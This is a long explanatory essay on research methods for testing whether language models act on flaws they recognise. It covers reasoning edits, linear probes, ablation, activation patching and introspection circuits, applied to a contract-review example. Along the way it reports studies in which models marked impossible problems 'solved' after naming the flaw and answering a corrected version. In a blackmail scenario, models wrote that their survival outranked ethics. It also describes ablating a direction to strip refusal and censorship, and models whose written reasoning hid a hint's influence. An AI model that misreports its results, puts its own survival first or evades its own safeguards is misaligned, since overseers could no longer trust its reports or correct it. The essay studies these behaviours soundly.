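Sometimes no note is needed, because the model writes down the flaw before giving its verdict. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid, and the other was impossible because of a single changed value or assumption. Each reply ended with a structured answer that included a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

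Three recent Claude models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) received 90 impossible problems in total and failed to reject 12. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not hold it down. The left end should lift, but the problem includes a gauge reading that shows it moving down. Fable 5.1 pointed out the inconsistency, ignored the reading, calculated the lift and reported success.

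Where the prose named the flaw, the model had already written the description when it chose the status, so lack of access is a poor explanation. But it would be unfair to call every case a weighting failure, because eight of the 12 cases involved a bad gauge reading, and ignoring such a reading is a sensible repair. A person reading the reply would see the repair, but software that read only the status would miss it. AI raters, not engineers, classified the replies.

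The available options also affected the verdict. In a later test, Yang and Wang replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Both models then rejected all 30 impossible problems; before the change, Opus 5 had rejected 12 and Opus 4.8 had rejected 9. Opus 4.8 also solved fewer valid problems, 19 instead of 24. The new format may have prompted the models to look for flaws as well as report them, since Opus 4.8 had not mentioned most of the flaws in the problems it failed to reject in the first round.

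A contract reviewer that can only approve or return a document may approve one that it would have approved with changes if it could. The researcher can add "approve with changes" as an option in every arm and count how many approvals move to it. If a model chooses that option and names the Tokyo clause, it has given the clause some weight.

All the arms should also run at the same time. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the later test with the same prompt. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its answers vary that much. A researcher who ran the arms on different days could mistake such a shift for the effect of a note.

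### Testing a sentence in the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they decide, so a researcher can remove or change parts of it. If the reasoning includes "The court clauses conflict", the researcher can delete the sentence, change it to say that both clauses point to Singapore, or restart the model just before it and see what the model writes instead. These experiments require full access to the reasoning and the ability to continue from any point in it, so open models are the easiest to study.

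The edit has to change the stated reason and leave the conclusion alone. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes replacing only a navigation model's reasoning, keeping the image and instructions the same. One edit changed "the navigation decision is to turn left" to "turn right". This shows that the model follows its written conclusion, but not that it uses the reasons it gave for it. Similarly, changing "I should return this contract" to "I should approve it" would not show whether the model weighed the Tokyo clause.

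Deleting a sentence has a different problem, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) restarted models repeatedly until a sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. A sentence's resilience is their term for the number of attempts this takes. They then compared decisions in the runs where the content stayed out with decisions in runs that contained the sentence.

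For a yes-or-no decision, they measured a sentence's effect as the change in the probability of a "yes" once the model had written it. For approval, this is:

effect = p(approve | reasoning up to and including the sentence) − p(approve | reasoning before the sentence)

They used this measure on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it decided whether to interview job applicants. Some of the most common sentences that pushed it towards "no" described the applicant as overqualified.

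The formula can understate the effect of a sentence that the model nearly always writes. Suppose the researcher restarts a review 100 times just before the sentence about the courts. The model names the conflict at that point in 80 runs and approves 26 of them (32.5%). It writes something else in the other 20 and approves 14 (70%). The formula compares the 32.5% with the approval rate across all 100 runs, which is 40%, and gives an effect of −7.5 points. Comparing it with the other 20 runs alone gives −37.5 points. For this reason, *Thought Anchors* (2025) recommends counting only replacement sentences that differ in meaning. Even the larger difference may understate the effect if some of those 20 runs name the conflict later.

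Restarting works best on contracts that the model sometimes approves and sometimes returns, because there would be no turning point to find in a contract that it always approves. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used restarting to locate the sentence at which a model decides to refuse a request. The researchers chose requests for which different pieces of reasoning led to different outcomes, but each piece led to much the same outcome every time.

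Writing a replacement sentence by hand is quicker but can give misleading results. Macar and colleagues inserted doubts or ethical concerns into models' reasoning to try to prevent blackmail in a fictional office scenario. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning had little effect on the decision. Sentences the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The models' later reasoning often ignored or quickly overrode inserted text that didn't fit the reasoning around it.

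Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) found in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that edits can also exaggerate the role of the reasoning. Their small Qwen3 models looked up a chain of invented facts and wrote down each step. In the larger model, changing a written step changed the answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. Changing only the activations at that step, with the text left alone, did so in 76.9%. A visible edit leaves a false statement for the model to reread, which may explain part of the difference.

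The two results may be compatible. In a lookup, each answer follows mechanically from the step before, so changing one step changes the answers after it. A decision about blackmail can rest on several considerations, and the model can recover from an odd sentence. Contract review is probably closer to the blackmail case, so if a handwritten edit didn't change the decision, that would be weak evidence that the model ignores the conflict.

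### Influences left out and reasons that do nothing

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer or gives a reason that didn't.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) put misleading cues into prompts and found that the cues shifted models' answers, but the models' explanations omitted them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length mentioned using a hint less than 20% of the time. Lanham and colleagues (2023) looked instead for stated reasons that don't affect the answer. They cut models' reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, and found that the answer often stayed the same.

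In more recent results, faithfulness varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites 2026 tests by Young in which the faithfulness of 12 open models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers had trained them than on their size. It also cites work by Han and colleagues in which training that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. A result for one reviewing model therefore may not hold for another, or for the same model after further training.

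Macar and colleagues show how a hint can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted longer and longer portions of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the portions grew. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model stopped to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

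A reviewing model could drift towards approval in the same way. If the instructions mention that the client hopes to sign today, the model may describe the conflict over courts accurately but use milder words and move on sooner. Deleting one sentence of the reasoning might then barely change the decision, because the influence would be spread throughout. Pasting the reasoning into a review whose instructions omit the remark about signing would reveal that influence.

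The blackmail experiments give the clearest example of stated reasons that have little effect on a decision. Some models wrote that their own survival took precedence over ethics, which reads like a motive. Those sentences were the easiest to remove, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome at even odds, that is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. An approval could likewise depend on a dull sentence about the next step rather than a dramatic one about the Tokyo clause.

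*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared reasoning that led the same model to opposite answers. Eight models or model variants answered factual questions after seeing a document that gave a wrong answer. In one version the model had first answered from memory, and in another it was instructed in the prompt to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases a model accepted the document's answer in one version and rejected it in the other.

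The reasoning hardly differed between the two versions, even when the answer changed. With phrases such as "the document says" removed, its similarity averaged 0.784 in those cases, where identical texts would score 1. The average was 0.817 when a model gave the same answer both times, and 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one case, a document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled his comet, astronomy and guitar teaching in both versions, but accepted the document's claim in one and rejected it in the other.

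This doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. The similarity score mostly reflects the subject matter, so a sentence such as "this does not match what I know" could decide the answer while barely changing the score. The models also received different instructions in the two versions, which may explain the different answers. Jeripity Venkata claims only a correlation, since the study didn't remove or replace any of the reasoning.

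The models' confidence ratings, given from 1 to 5 after reasoning and before answering, were somewhat more informative. On obscure subjects, lower ratings were associated with accepting the document, and the ratings correlated weakly (0.134) with whether the model had known the answer beforehand. Among 2,263 responses that accepted the document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one in which the reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong.

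That is very different from what Yang and Wang saw, perhaps because the question here was only about the disputed fact, so rejecting the document settled the answer. In a contract review, a conflict between two clauses is only one consideration, and a model can acknowledge it and still find grounds to approve. Two reviews might describe the conflict between Singapore and Tokyo in nearly the same words and differ only in whether the next sentence treats it as a reason not to sign. Restarting the model just before that sentence would show whether the sentence determines the approval.

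## Testing inside the model whether the recognition is used

Restarting a model just before a sentence tests only what the model writes. A model could detect the clash between Singapore and Tokyo without writing about it, and any effect on the approval would then occur only through its activations. If the model has open weights, meaning anyone can download and run it, a researcher can read and change those activations.

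The resulting evidence can be weak or strong. From weakest to strongest, a researcher might find that:

1. a linear probe separates flawed contracts from clean ones
2. the probe also works on kinds of flaw that were not in its training examples
3. removing what the probe detects makes the model approve more flawed contracts
4. copying it from a flawed run into a clean run makes the model approve fewer clean contracts.

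Only removing or copying the signal tests Harding's condition of use.

### What a linear probe can find

A linear probe can score perfectly without showing that a model recognises anything. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, gave nine open models 24 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and 24 comparable questions on other subjects. Linear probes sorted all 48 correctly at every layer he tested. He then retrained the probes for one model, Qwen3-8B, on randomly shuffled labels. From the third layer onwards, they still matched all 48 labels.

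Each activation in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a probe has 4,096 weights to adjust and only 48 labels to match. Fitting it is like solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which almost always has a solution, whatever the labels are.

Testing the probe on new examples removes this problem. When Frank did this, accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, which is chance, while accuracy with the real labels was between 73% and 100%, depending on the model. He also trained probes on five of the six sensitive subjects and tested them on the sixth. Average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models, which suggests that the models represent political sensitivity in general, not only particular subjects.

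Those averages are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results. GLM-4 averaged 94.8% at its best layer but 78.8% across the middle and later layers. Two of the six subjects had only two test questions each.

For contracts, the equivalent test is to train a probe on conflicts over courts and liability, then test it on conflicts over confidentiality. Both versions of an agreement should be in the same set, either training or test.

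A probe can also succeed by memorising wording. Frank compares his checks with the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn. In a control task for contracts, the researcher would give each standard clause an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict that label in new agreements. If the probe does almost as well on this task as on real flaws, its success with flaws may come mostly from memorisation. Another useful check is to train a classifier on word counts. If it does as well as the probe, the contract's vocabulary is enough to explain the result.

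### Comparing a probe with the model's answers

*Interpretability without actionability* gets its gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting a detection rate of 45.1% from a ranking score of 98.2%. Only the detection rate depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. A model that called every case hazardous would detect 100% of the hazards, and the same subtraction would give a gap of −1.8 points.

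At its best layer, the classifier labelled 96.3% of the 400 medical cases correctly. The model's answers were right in 281 cases, or 70.3%, a gap in accuracy of 26 points. Labelling every case benign would have been right 64% of the time.

Another fair method is to compare the model and the classifier at the same false alarm rate. The model raised a false alarm in 40 of the 256 benign cases, or 15.6%. If the classifier's scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, its ranking score corresponds to a d' of about 2.97, and it would detect about 97% of the hazards at that false alarm rate. The gap between their detection rates is then about 52 percentage points, which is close to the published figure only by chance.

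The model's 45.1% detection rate is doubtful. The researchers counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor". The model often wrote things like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which were not on the list. A better list raised the rate to 72.9%. A fair comparison would have to recount the false alarms with that list too.

Vocabulary and style may also account for much of the classifier's score. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones came from real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell the physician's writing from real messages would be right in 80% of cases. The score was already 96.4% at the first layer, before the model had done most of its processing. Testing the classifier on the physician's cases alone would be better. On those, the model flagged 47% of the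 hazardous cases and 32% of the benign ones. Pairs of contracts that differ in a single clause avoid this difference in style.

### Knowing that a tool is needed

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* compares a probe for whether a model needs a tool with a probe for whether it calls one. The researchers gave four small open models arithmetic problems and factual questions. They counted a tool, such as a calculator, as necessary if the model got the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The models called the tool when they didn't need it, or failed to call it when they did, on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

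One linear probe predicted whether the model needed the tool, and another predicted whether the model would call it. Each probe's weights define a direction in the activations. In the late layers, at the last token before the model's answer, the two directions were nearly at right angles. The paper concludes that models often represent the need for a tool internally but don't call it.

The probes don't fully support that conclusion. Need and action were only loosely related in the models' behaviour, so probes trained to predict them would probably point in different directions anyway. The angle between the probes also doesn't show what later processing does with either signal. Because the researchers trained the first probe on whether the tool was actually needed, it may detect features of the problem that the model never uses as a sign of need. The researchers note that need was easier to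 detect in arithmetic, where harder problems also look longer and more complicated.

By the paper's counts, Qwen3-8B called the calculator in 76% of the problems where it needed one and 45% of those where it didn't, so its decisions tracked need to some extent. Llama 3.2 3B called it in 25% of the problems where it needed one and 31% of the others. The problems weren't matched pairs, so these differences don't measure weight, but they show that "knowing without doing" covers models that behave quite differently.

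The researchers used the probe to control tool calls from outside the model, forcing a call whenever the probe predicted a need and blocking it otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's rate of mistakes about when to call from 41.6% to 9.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 37.8% to 14.8%. A company could likewise use a probe to hold back contracts for a lawyer to check, even if the reviewing model never used the information the probe detects.

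The paper cites a related result on abstention by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's activations can show that the model is unable to solve a maths problem. The models still go on reasoning about the problem at length instead of stopping. Here too, finding a signal in the activations doesn't establish that the model has any process for acting on it.

### Removing the signal

To test whether a model uses the information, a researcher can ablate the direction that carries it. Let h be the activations and v a direction of length 1, such as the average difference between flawed and clean contracts. The product h·v measures how far the activations extend along v. Frank's formula is:

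h′ = h − α(h·v)v

After the edit, the component along v is (1 − α) times its original size:

| α | Component along v afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | removed |
| 2 | reversed, same size |
| 8 | reversed, 7 times the size |
| 20 | reversed, 19 times the size |

Only α = 1 removes the component. In his main series of tests on Qwen3-8B, Frank used 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20. Most refusals to answer sensitive questions persisted at 2 and disappeared at 8. At 8, he was pushing the activations hard in the opposite direction, which can change behaviour even if the original signal had no effect. The experiment shows that the model responds to a strong push along this direction, which is weaker evidence that it uses the signal than a change caused by removal would be.

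Frank also chose the strength that worked partly from results on the same questions he then used to measure the effect. He repeated the test with separate questions to rule out that problem, but the unedited model already answered all ten, so there were no refusals to eliminate.

Frank also reports that removing the direction ended censorship in three other models and produced accurate answers. However, the hand-coded answers changed so little that the differences could easily be chance. After the edit, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive answers fell from 6 to 4 (counts calculated from his percentages).

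The edit affected Qwen3-8B differently. After it, 39% of the model's answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave the wrong date. Frank infers that the direction carries factual knowledge as well as political sensitivity. That may be right, since editing a direction for ordinary safety refusals produced no wrong events. But 19% of the answers after the political edit were also incoherent, so the size of that edit may have contributed to the errors. If a model reviewing contracts approves more often after such an edit, it might have lost the ability to follow the contract.

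Control edits help to rule this out. Frank also edited sentiment, formality, and random directions, and none of these edits changed the refusal rate by more than 8.3 percentage points in any model. Random directions are a weak control if the researcher uses the same formula, because the component of h along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically only about 1/64 as long as h, so removing it barely changes the activations. The control edit should change the activations by as much as the real edit does.

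Removing one direction may also leave information about the flaw in other directions. In amnesic probing, the researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats this until no new probe does better than chance on unseen contracts. The model then decides whether to approve. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions and has the model decide again. If approvals rise only when the information about the flaw is removed, the model was using it.

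If approvals don't change, a later layer may have recomputed the conflict from the clauses themselves, so the researcher should repeat the edit at every layer and every token after the second clause. Even then, the model could be using information in a form that no linear probe can detect.

### Detection, routing and output

Frank explains his results with a three-stage account in which a model detects a subject, a learned policy routes it towards a kind of response, and the model generates that response. He thinks training after the initial phase mostly changes the routing and leaves the knowledge in place.

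The best support is that the same model can respond differently to the same subject. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, so it clearly had the knowledge, but it refused some questions on the same subjects in Chinese. Yi-1.5-9B separated sensitive questions from others in its activations but refused none of them in English. Frank takes this to mean that the model detected the sensitive questions but did not route that detection to a refusal.

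A reviewer might work the same way, detecting the conflict over courts and then routing it to a refusal, a comment in the margin or nothing. The account is a useful description, but Frank says he inferred the stages from behaviour and edits, and that other internal arrangements could produce the same results. To show that routing is a separate process, he would need to find the components that do the routing and change them without affecting detection.

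### Failed attempts to correct the model

The medical study tested methods for using readable information about hazards to improve answers. It used Qwen 2.5 7B and Steerling-8B, which is built to process information through thousands of labelled medical concepts. The table shows the best result for each method, with two random controls.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
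|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 hazard features set to typical levels | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random push at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

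The Steerling results look like random disturbance. The model detected 36% of these hazards before the edit. If the edit had replaced its answers with unrelated ones that detected hazards at the same rate, it would have corrected about 36% of the misses and lost about 64% of the detections. Switching off random concepts came close to that, correcting 31% of the misses and losing 62% of the detections.

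The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find 3,695 features in Qwen associated with hazards. They raised the 20 most strongly associated features to the levels typical of detected hazards, but no verdict changed, even at double strength. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. The edit may also have been too weak to do anything, and they had no edit of the same kind known to change verdicts to compare it with.

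The last two methods pushed Qwen's activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. The strongest push corrected 19 misses and lost only 4 detections. A random push at half that strength did much worse, so the direction probably matters. However, the researchers computed the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they counted corrections and losses only among hazardous cases. If the push also made the model raise more alarms about benign patients, it may only have lowered the criterion c, without making the model better at using what it had registered.

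These results don't show that the model ignores its information about hazards. Adding a signal at one layer may fail because the edit is crude. The researchers also didn't test whether the 65 correct detections depended on that information, which would have required removing the direction that separates hazardous from benign cases and checking whether the detections disappeared. They instead shifted the model's activations along a different direction that was only moderately aligned with it.

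### Transplanting activations between runs

In activation patching, a researcher saves activations from one run and puts them into another at the same layer and position. For contracts, the researcher would run the agreement with the Tokyo clause, save the activations just before the verdict, and put them into a run on the clean control. If the model then sends back the clean agreement more often than it does after patching from another clean agreement, the activations carried something about the flawed agreement that affects the verdict. Patching from the clean run into the flawed one should raise approvals.

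Patching a whole layer copies everything that differs between the runs. Patching a single direction is more specific, but it can create an effect that never occurs in normal processing. Suppose two numbers in a layer behave like this:

- The first is 0 for clean contracts and 2 for flawed ones, but no later layer uses it.
- The second is 0 for both. If it rose above 0.5, the model would return the contract.

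The model approves both contracts, so the flaw has no weight in its decision. Now a researcher patches only the direction halfway between the two numbers' axes, v = (1, 1)/√2. The runs differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along v is (1, 1). The patch changes the clean run from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the model returns the contract.

The patch makes an unused signal activate a normally inactive part of the model that can change the verdict, so the researcher can mistake the patched direction for the one the model uses to weigh the flaw. Patching both numbers gives (2, 0), and the model approves as before. Researchers should therefore patch the whole layer first. If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, this illusion is probably the reason. The risk is greatest when the researcher chose the direction by searching for the one that changes the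 verdict most.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason (2026)* describes a failure that would be informative to study with patching. Models designed to reason at length solved at least 94.7% of a set of problems, but were worse at judging other people's solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. The best model, Claude Fable 5, judged 83.4% of those solutions correctly. All the models did poorly when steps were missing, though most noticed circular reasoning. When the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong, every model judged at least 90.5% of solutions correctly.

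One explanation is that a correct answer makes the models lenient about the reasoning. To test this, a researcher could give a model two solutions with the same invalid reasoning, one ending in the right answer and one in a wrong answer, and patch the activations at the answer from one run into the other. If this changed the model's verdict on the reasoning, the model would be basing that verdict on the answer. A model reviewing a contract might similarly approve it because its overall form looks right, even though the model has detected a conflict between two clauses.

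### A circuit that turns detection into a report

The closest account of how a concern inside a model leads to a report comes from concept injection experiments on introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how injecting a concept into Gemma 3 27B leads the model to report that it has noticed an injection. The researchers used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that break a layer's computation into features.

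When nobody has injected anything, features in the later layers, which the paper calls gates, push the model towards answering "No". An injected concept activates other features, called evidence carriers, soon after the point of injection, and these suppress the gates. Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers each contribute a little. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these suppress many of the same gates. Once the gates are suppressed enough, the model can report the injection.

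With an injection, the model reported noticing something in 39.5% of trials. When the researchers reset the main gates to their values from a run without an injection, the rate fell to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials, although it normally never did. Most reports therefore depend on the gates, and changing the gates alone is enough to produce some.

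Resetting the gates damaged the model's information about the concept much less. The researchers made the model begin its answer by saying it had detected a thought, then asked it to name the thought. It succeeded in 57.7% of trials normally and 46.2% with the gates reset. Most of the information survived while the report disappeared, which is the sort of separation that Fukui's phrase about seeing a defect without minding it would require.

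Besides the gates, a direction associated with refusing requests suppresses reports. Removing it raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that training the model to refuse also taught it to deny having thoughts.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, separated whether a model reports anything from what it reports. They showed three smaller models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". The models identified the right word in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. They were more reliable without an injection, correctly answering "none" in 63% to 89% of trials. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score and wrongly named a word in the other 37%.

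The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that carry information between tokens. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affected whether the model named any word. One or two later heads, which they call router heads, affected which word it named. To avoid choosing heads that only worked on particular examples, they selected them using one set of labels and tested them with other labels, words and concepts. In the validation tests, random groups of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

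Their most useful experiment combined activations from different runs. They took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another word, then patched both into a run with no injection. The models named the router's word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's word in only 3% to 5%. When they patched clean gate outputs into an injected run, many reports disappeared, and supplying router outputs from an injected run didn't fully restore them.

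The earlier study found that no single attention head in Gemma 3 27B contributed much to the effect, and traced most of it to the feed-forward networks that follow attention. Zou and colleagues used other models and a different task, and selected attention heads as a group rather than individually, so the findings may be compatible. In both studies, the components that determine whether the model reports something differ from those that determine what it reports.

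These circuits differ from concern about a contract in several ways:

- The model detects an artificial disturbance in its activations, whereas a reviewer has to compare two clauses in a text.
- The researchers ask about the disturbance directly, so the model's reply is closer to a probe answer than to an approval.
- Nothing depends on how serious the disturbance is, but a concern-to-report mechanism has to respond to severity.

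There is also no particular reason to expect the same circuit to serve both purposes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that separate, narrow circuits are the most ordinary explanation for the abilities it reports. But the experiments show what a finding about contracts could look like. A reviewing model might approve by default unless evidence of a flaw suppresses that default. Recognizing a flaw could then fail to change the verdict because it doesn't suppress the default enough.

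### A protocol for an open model

Of the models Fukui tested, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B have open weights. Llama rarely found the contradictions even when it read a whole document, so DeepSeek-R1 or a newer open model would be a better subject. The researcher could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the contracts.** Reuse the paired agreements from the approval tests, including those with the blocking flaw, and keep the flaws that the model usually recognises.
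2. **Save the activations.** Record them in runs without a private question, at the two clauses and just before the verdict. Also record them before the model writes anything about the flaw, because a later probe might detect only the model's own sentence.
3. **Train the probe.** Test it on new agreements and on a kind of flaw left out of training, and repeat the training with shuffled labels.
4. **Remove the signal.** Set the component along v to its average for clean contracts, which is a more normal value than zero. Compare this with control edits of the same size.
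5. **Transplant it.** Patch whole layers first and then smaller parts, from flawed to clean runs and back. Patch between two clean agreements as a control.
6. **Read the reviews.** Check whether the model names the flaw when an edit makes it return a contract.

The researcher should use one set of agreements to fix the layer, direction and strength of each edit, then measure the effects on another set.

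It is essential to apply each edit to clean contracts as well as flawed ones. In this invented example, the unedited model approves 90% of clean agreements and 75% of flawed ones:

| Edit | Clean approved | Flawed approved | Weight in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 75% | −1.10 |
| Control direction removed | 90% | 76% | −1.04 |
| Flaw direction A removed | 91% | 88% | −0.32 |
| Flaw direction B removed | 95% | 86% | −1.13 |

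Removing either flaw direction raises approval of flawed contracts by a similar amount, so clean contracts are needed to distinguish the two effects. Removing direction A takes away most of the flaw's weight and hardly affects approval of clean contracts, so the model was using that direction to tell flawed contracts from clean ones. Removing direction B makes the model approve both kinds more often, and the flaw's weight stays about the same.

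Removal can't reveal much if the flaw had no weight. When the model approves 90% of both versions, the edit has no difference to reduce. The positions where the probe works are then more informative. If the probe detects the conflict at the Tokyo clause but not just before the verdict, an access failure is likely, although the information could still be present in a form the probe can't detect. If the probe also works just before the verdict and the model still returns contracts with the blocking flaw, a weighting failure is more likely.

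If a note containing the model's own description makes it return the agreement in the text experiments, the researcher can patch activations at the verdict from that run into the run without a note, one layer at a time. The earliest layer at which the patch changes the decision shows roughly where information from the note begins to affect it. If the model approves even with the note, the researcher can patch in activations from a run in which it returned a contract with the blocking flaw. If the model then returns the agreement, the path to a refusal is intact and the conflict over courts isn't activating it strongly enough.

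Zou and colleagues' combined patch could also be adapted to contracts. The researcher would first need to find one set of components that affects whether the model returns an agreement and another that affects which flaw it names. In a run on a clean agreement, the researcher could then replace the first set's outputs with those from an agreement with the Tokyo clause, and the second set's with those from an agreement with a voided liability cap. If the model returned the clean agreement and cited a voided liability cap, that would be good evidence that it has a shared process for reporting flaws. Repeating the experiment with flaws of different severity would show whether the process responds to how much is at stake.

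### What outsiders can test on a closed model

Most of the models in Fukui's study are closed, including Opus 4.7, which reviewed the licence agreement. Outsiders can still use paired contracts to measure how much weight a flaw gets, and they can add notes before the decision. If the service returns next-word probabilities, they can also compare the probability of "approve", which takes far fewer runs than counting verdicts.

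Those tests can show that a flaw has no weight, or that the model gives it weight only after reading a description, but not whether the unassisted model had the conflict in its activations when it approved. Testing an open model that behaves the same way could suggest an answer, but Frank found that a political direction from one model had no clear effect in another, so findings about one model's internals may not apply to another. Only Anthropic, or someone to whom it gives access, could run the probes and transplants on Opus 4.7.

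## Why a recognised flaw can leave the decision unchanged

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of Opus 4.7, but anyone can run tests whose results should differ depending on why the approval didn't change. The table lists five possible causes.

| Possible cause | What the tests should show |
|---|---|
| The recognition never reached the decision | Adding the model's own description of the flaw lowers approval |
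| The model judged the flaw minor | The description alone changes little, but stating the consequence lowers approval |
| Another aim, such as finishing or pleasing the client, outweighed the flaw | Approval falls when the researcher removes the deadline or the client's wishes and leaves the contract alone |
| Training tied the verdict to other cues | Approval follows the cue, such as a polished layout, whether or not the flaw is there |
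| The instructions left no place for an objection | Approvals move to a new option such as "approve with changes" |

Several causes can act in the same review, so a researcher may find that two or three of these changes each lower approval somewhat.

### How often models name a flaw and then ignore it

The highest figures come from *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which tested causal reasoning by giving five models 1,000 short scenarios, each with a trap that undermines a causal claim. In a typical scenario, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A model names the flaw and ignores it if it points out the difference in experience but still credits the ball for the better scores.

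| Model | Named the flaw | Named it but ignored it | Share of named flaws ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | 51.1% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 47.9% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 51.0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 49.5% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2% | 55.2% | 63% |

These figures don't measure the weight of the flaws, because every scenario contained one. A model that endorsed half of the flawed claims but 90% of sound ones would give the flaws a weight of −2.2 in log-odds, twice the weight of the conflict over courts in the earlier invented example.

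The same paper reports much better results for four of these models. On 1,360 different scenarios at the same level of difficulty, where the claim was tempting but wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 1.5% of the claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.7%, Llama 3.3 70B 15.1% and GPT-3.5 17.3%. Besides the change of scenarios, the scoring may explain part of the gap. To get full credit for a refusal, a response had to name the trap, state what information was missing and decline to endorse the claim, so a response could lean against the claim without getting full credit. All five models are now old.

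Nine newer models did much better in the oncology study, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. They mentioned the correct next step without adopting it in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, usually because they didn't commit to any option. When a guideline allowed two or three treatments, some answers listed the right one and then requested more information. Others identified the genetic marker that should determine the choice but then presented several treatments side by side. The most cautious models had the highest rates, led by Qwen 3.6-Plus at 9.1%.

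A contract reviewer with this habit would send back sound agreements, the opposite error from approving flawed ones. The oncology result therefore can't be used to estimate how often models approve a document after describing a flaw in it.

The oncology percentages also look too small next to those from *CausalT5k*, because they are shares of all items and the models got most items wrong. Assuming every correct decision also mentioned the correct step, Qwen 3.6-Plus failed to adopt the step in about 23% of the items where it mentioned it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in about 16%. Both figures are still far below the 54% to 66% in *CausalT5k*.

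### The recognition may never reach the decision

Fukui's groups are the most likely examples of an access failure, since a worker's private answer may never have reached whoever wrote the report. A single model can have the same problem if it approves before working out that two clauses conflict. In that case, letting it reason first should help.

Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, tested this with defective medical texts. They took four published documents for grading diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina, and found eyes that the rules don't cover. The English screening definitions, for example, assign no retinopathy grade to an eye whose only finding is a hard exudate, a yellow fatty deposit, because the healthy grade excludes any sign of disease and the next grade allows an exudate only alongside other signs. Other eyes fit two or more categories.

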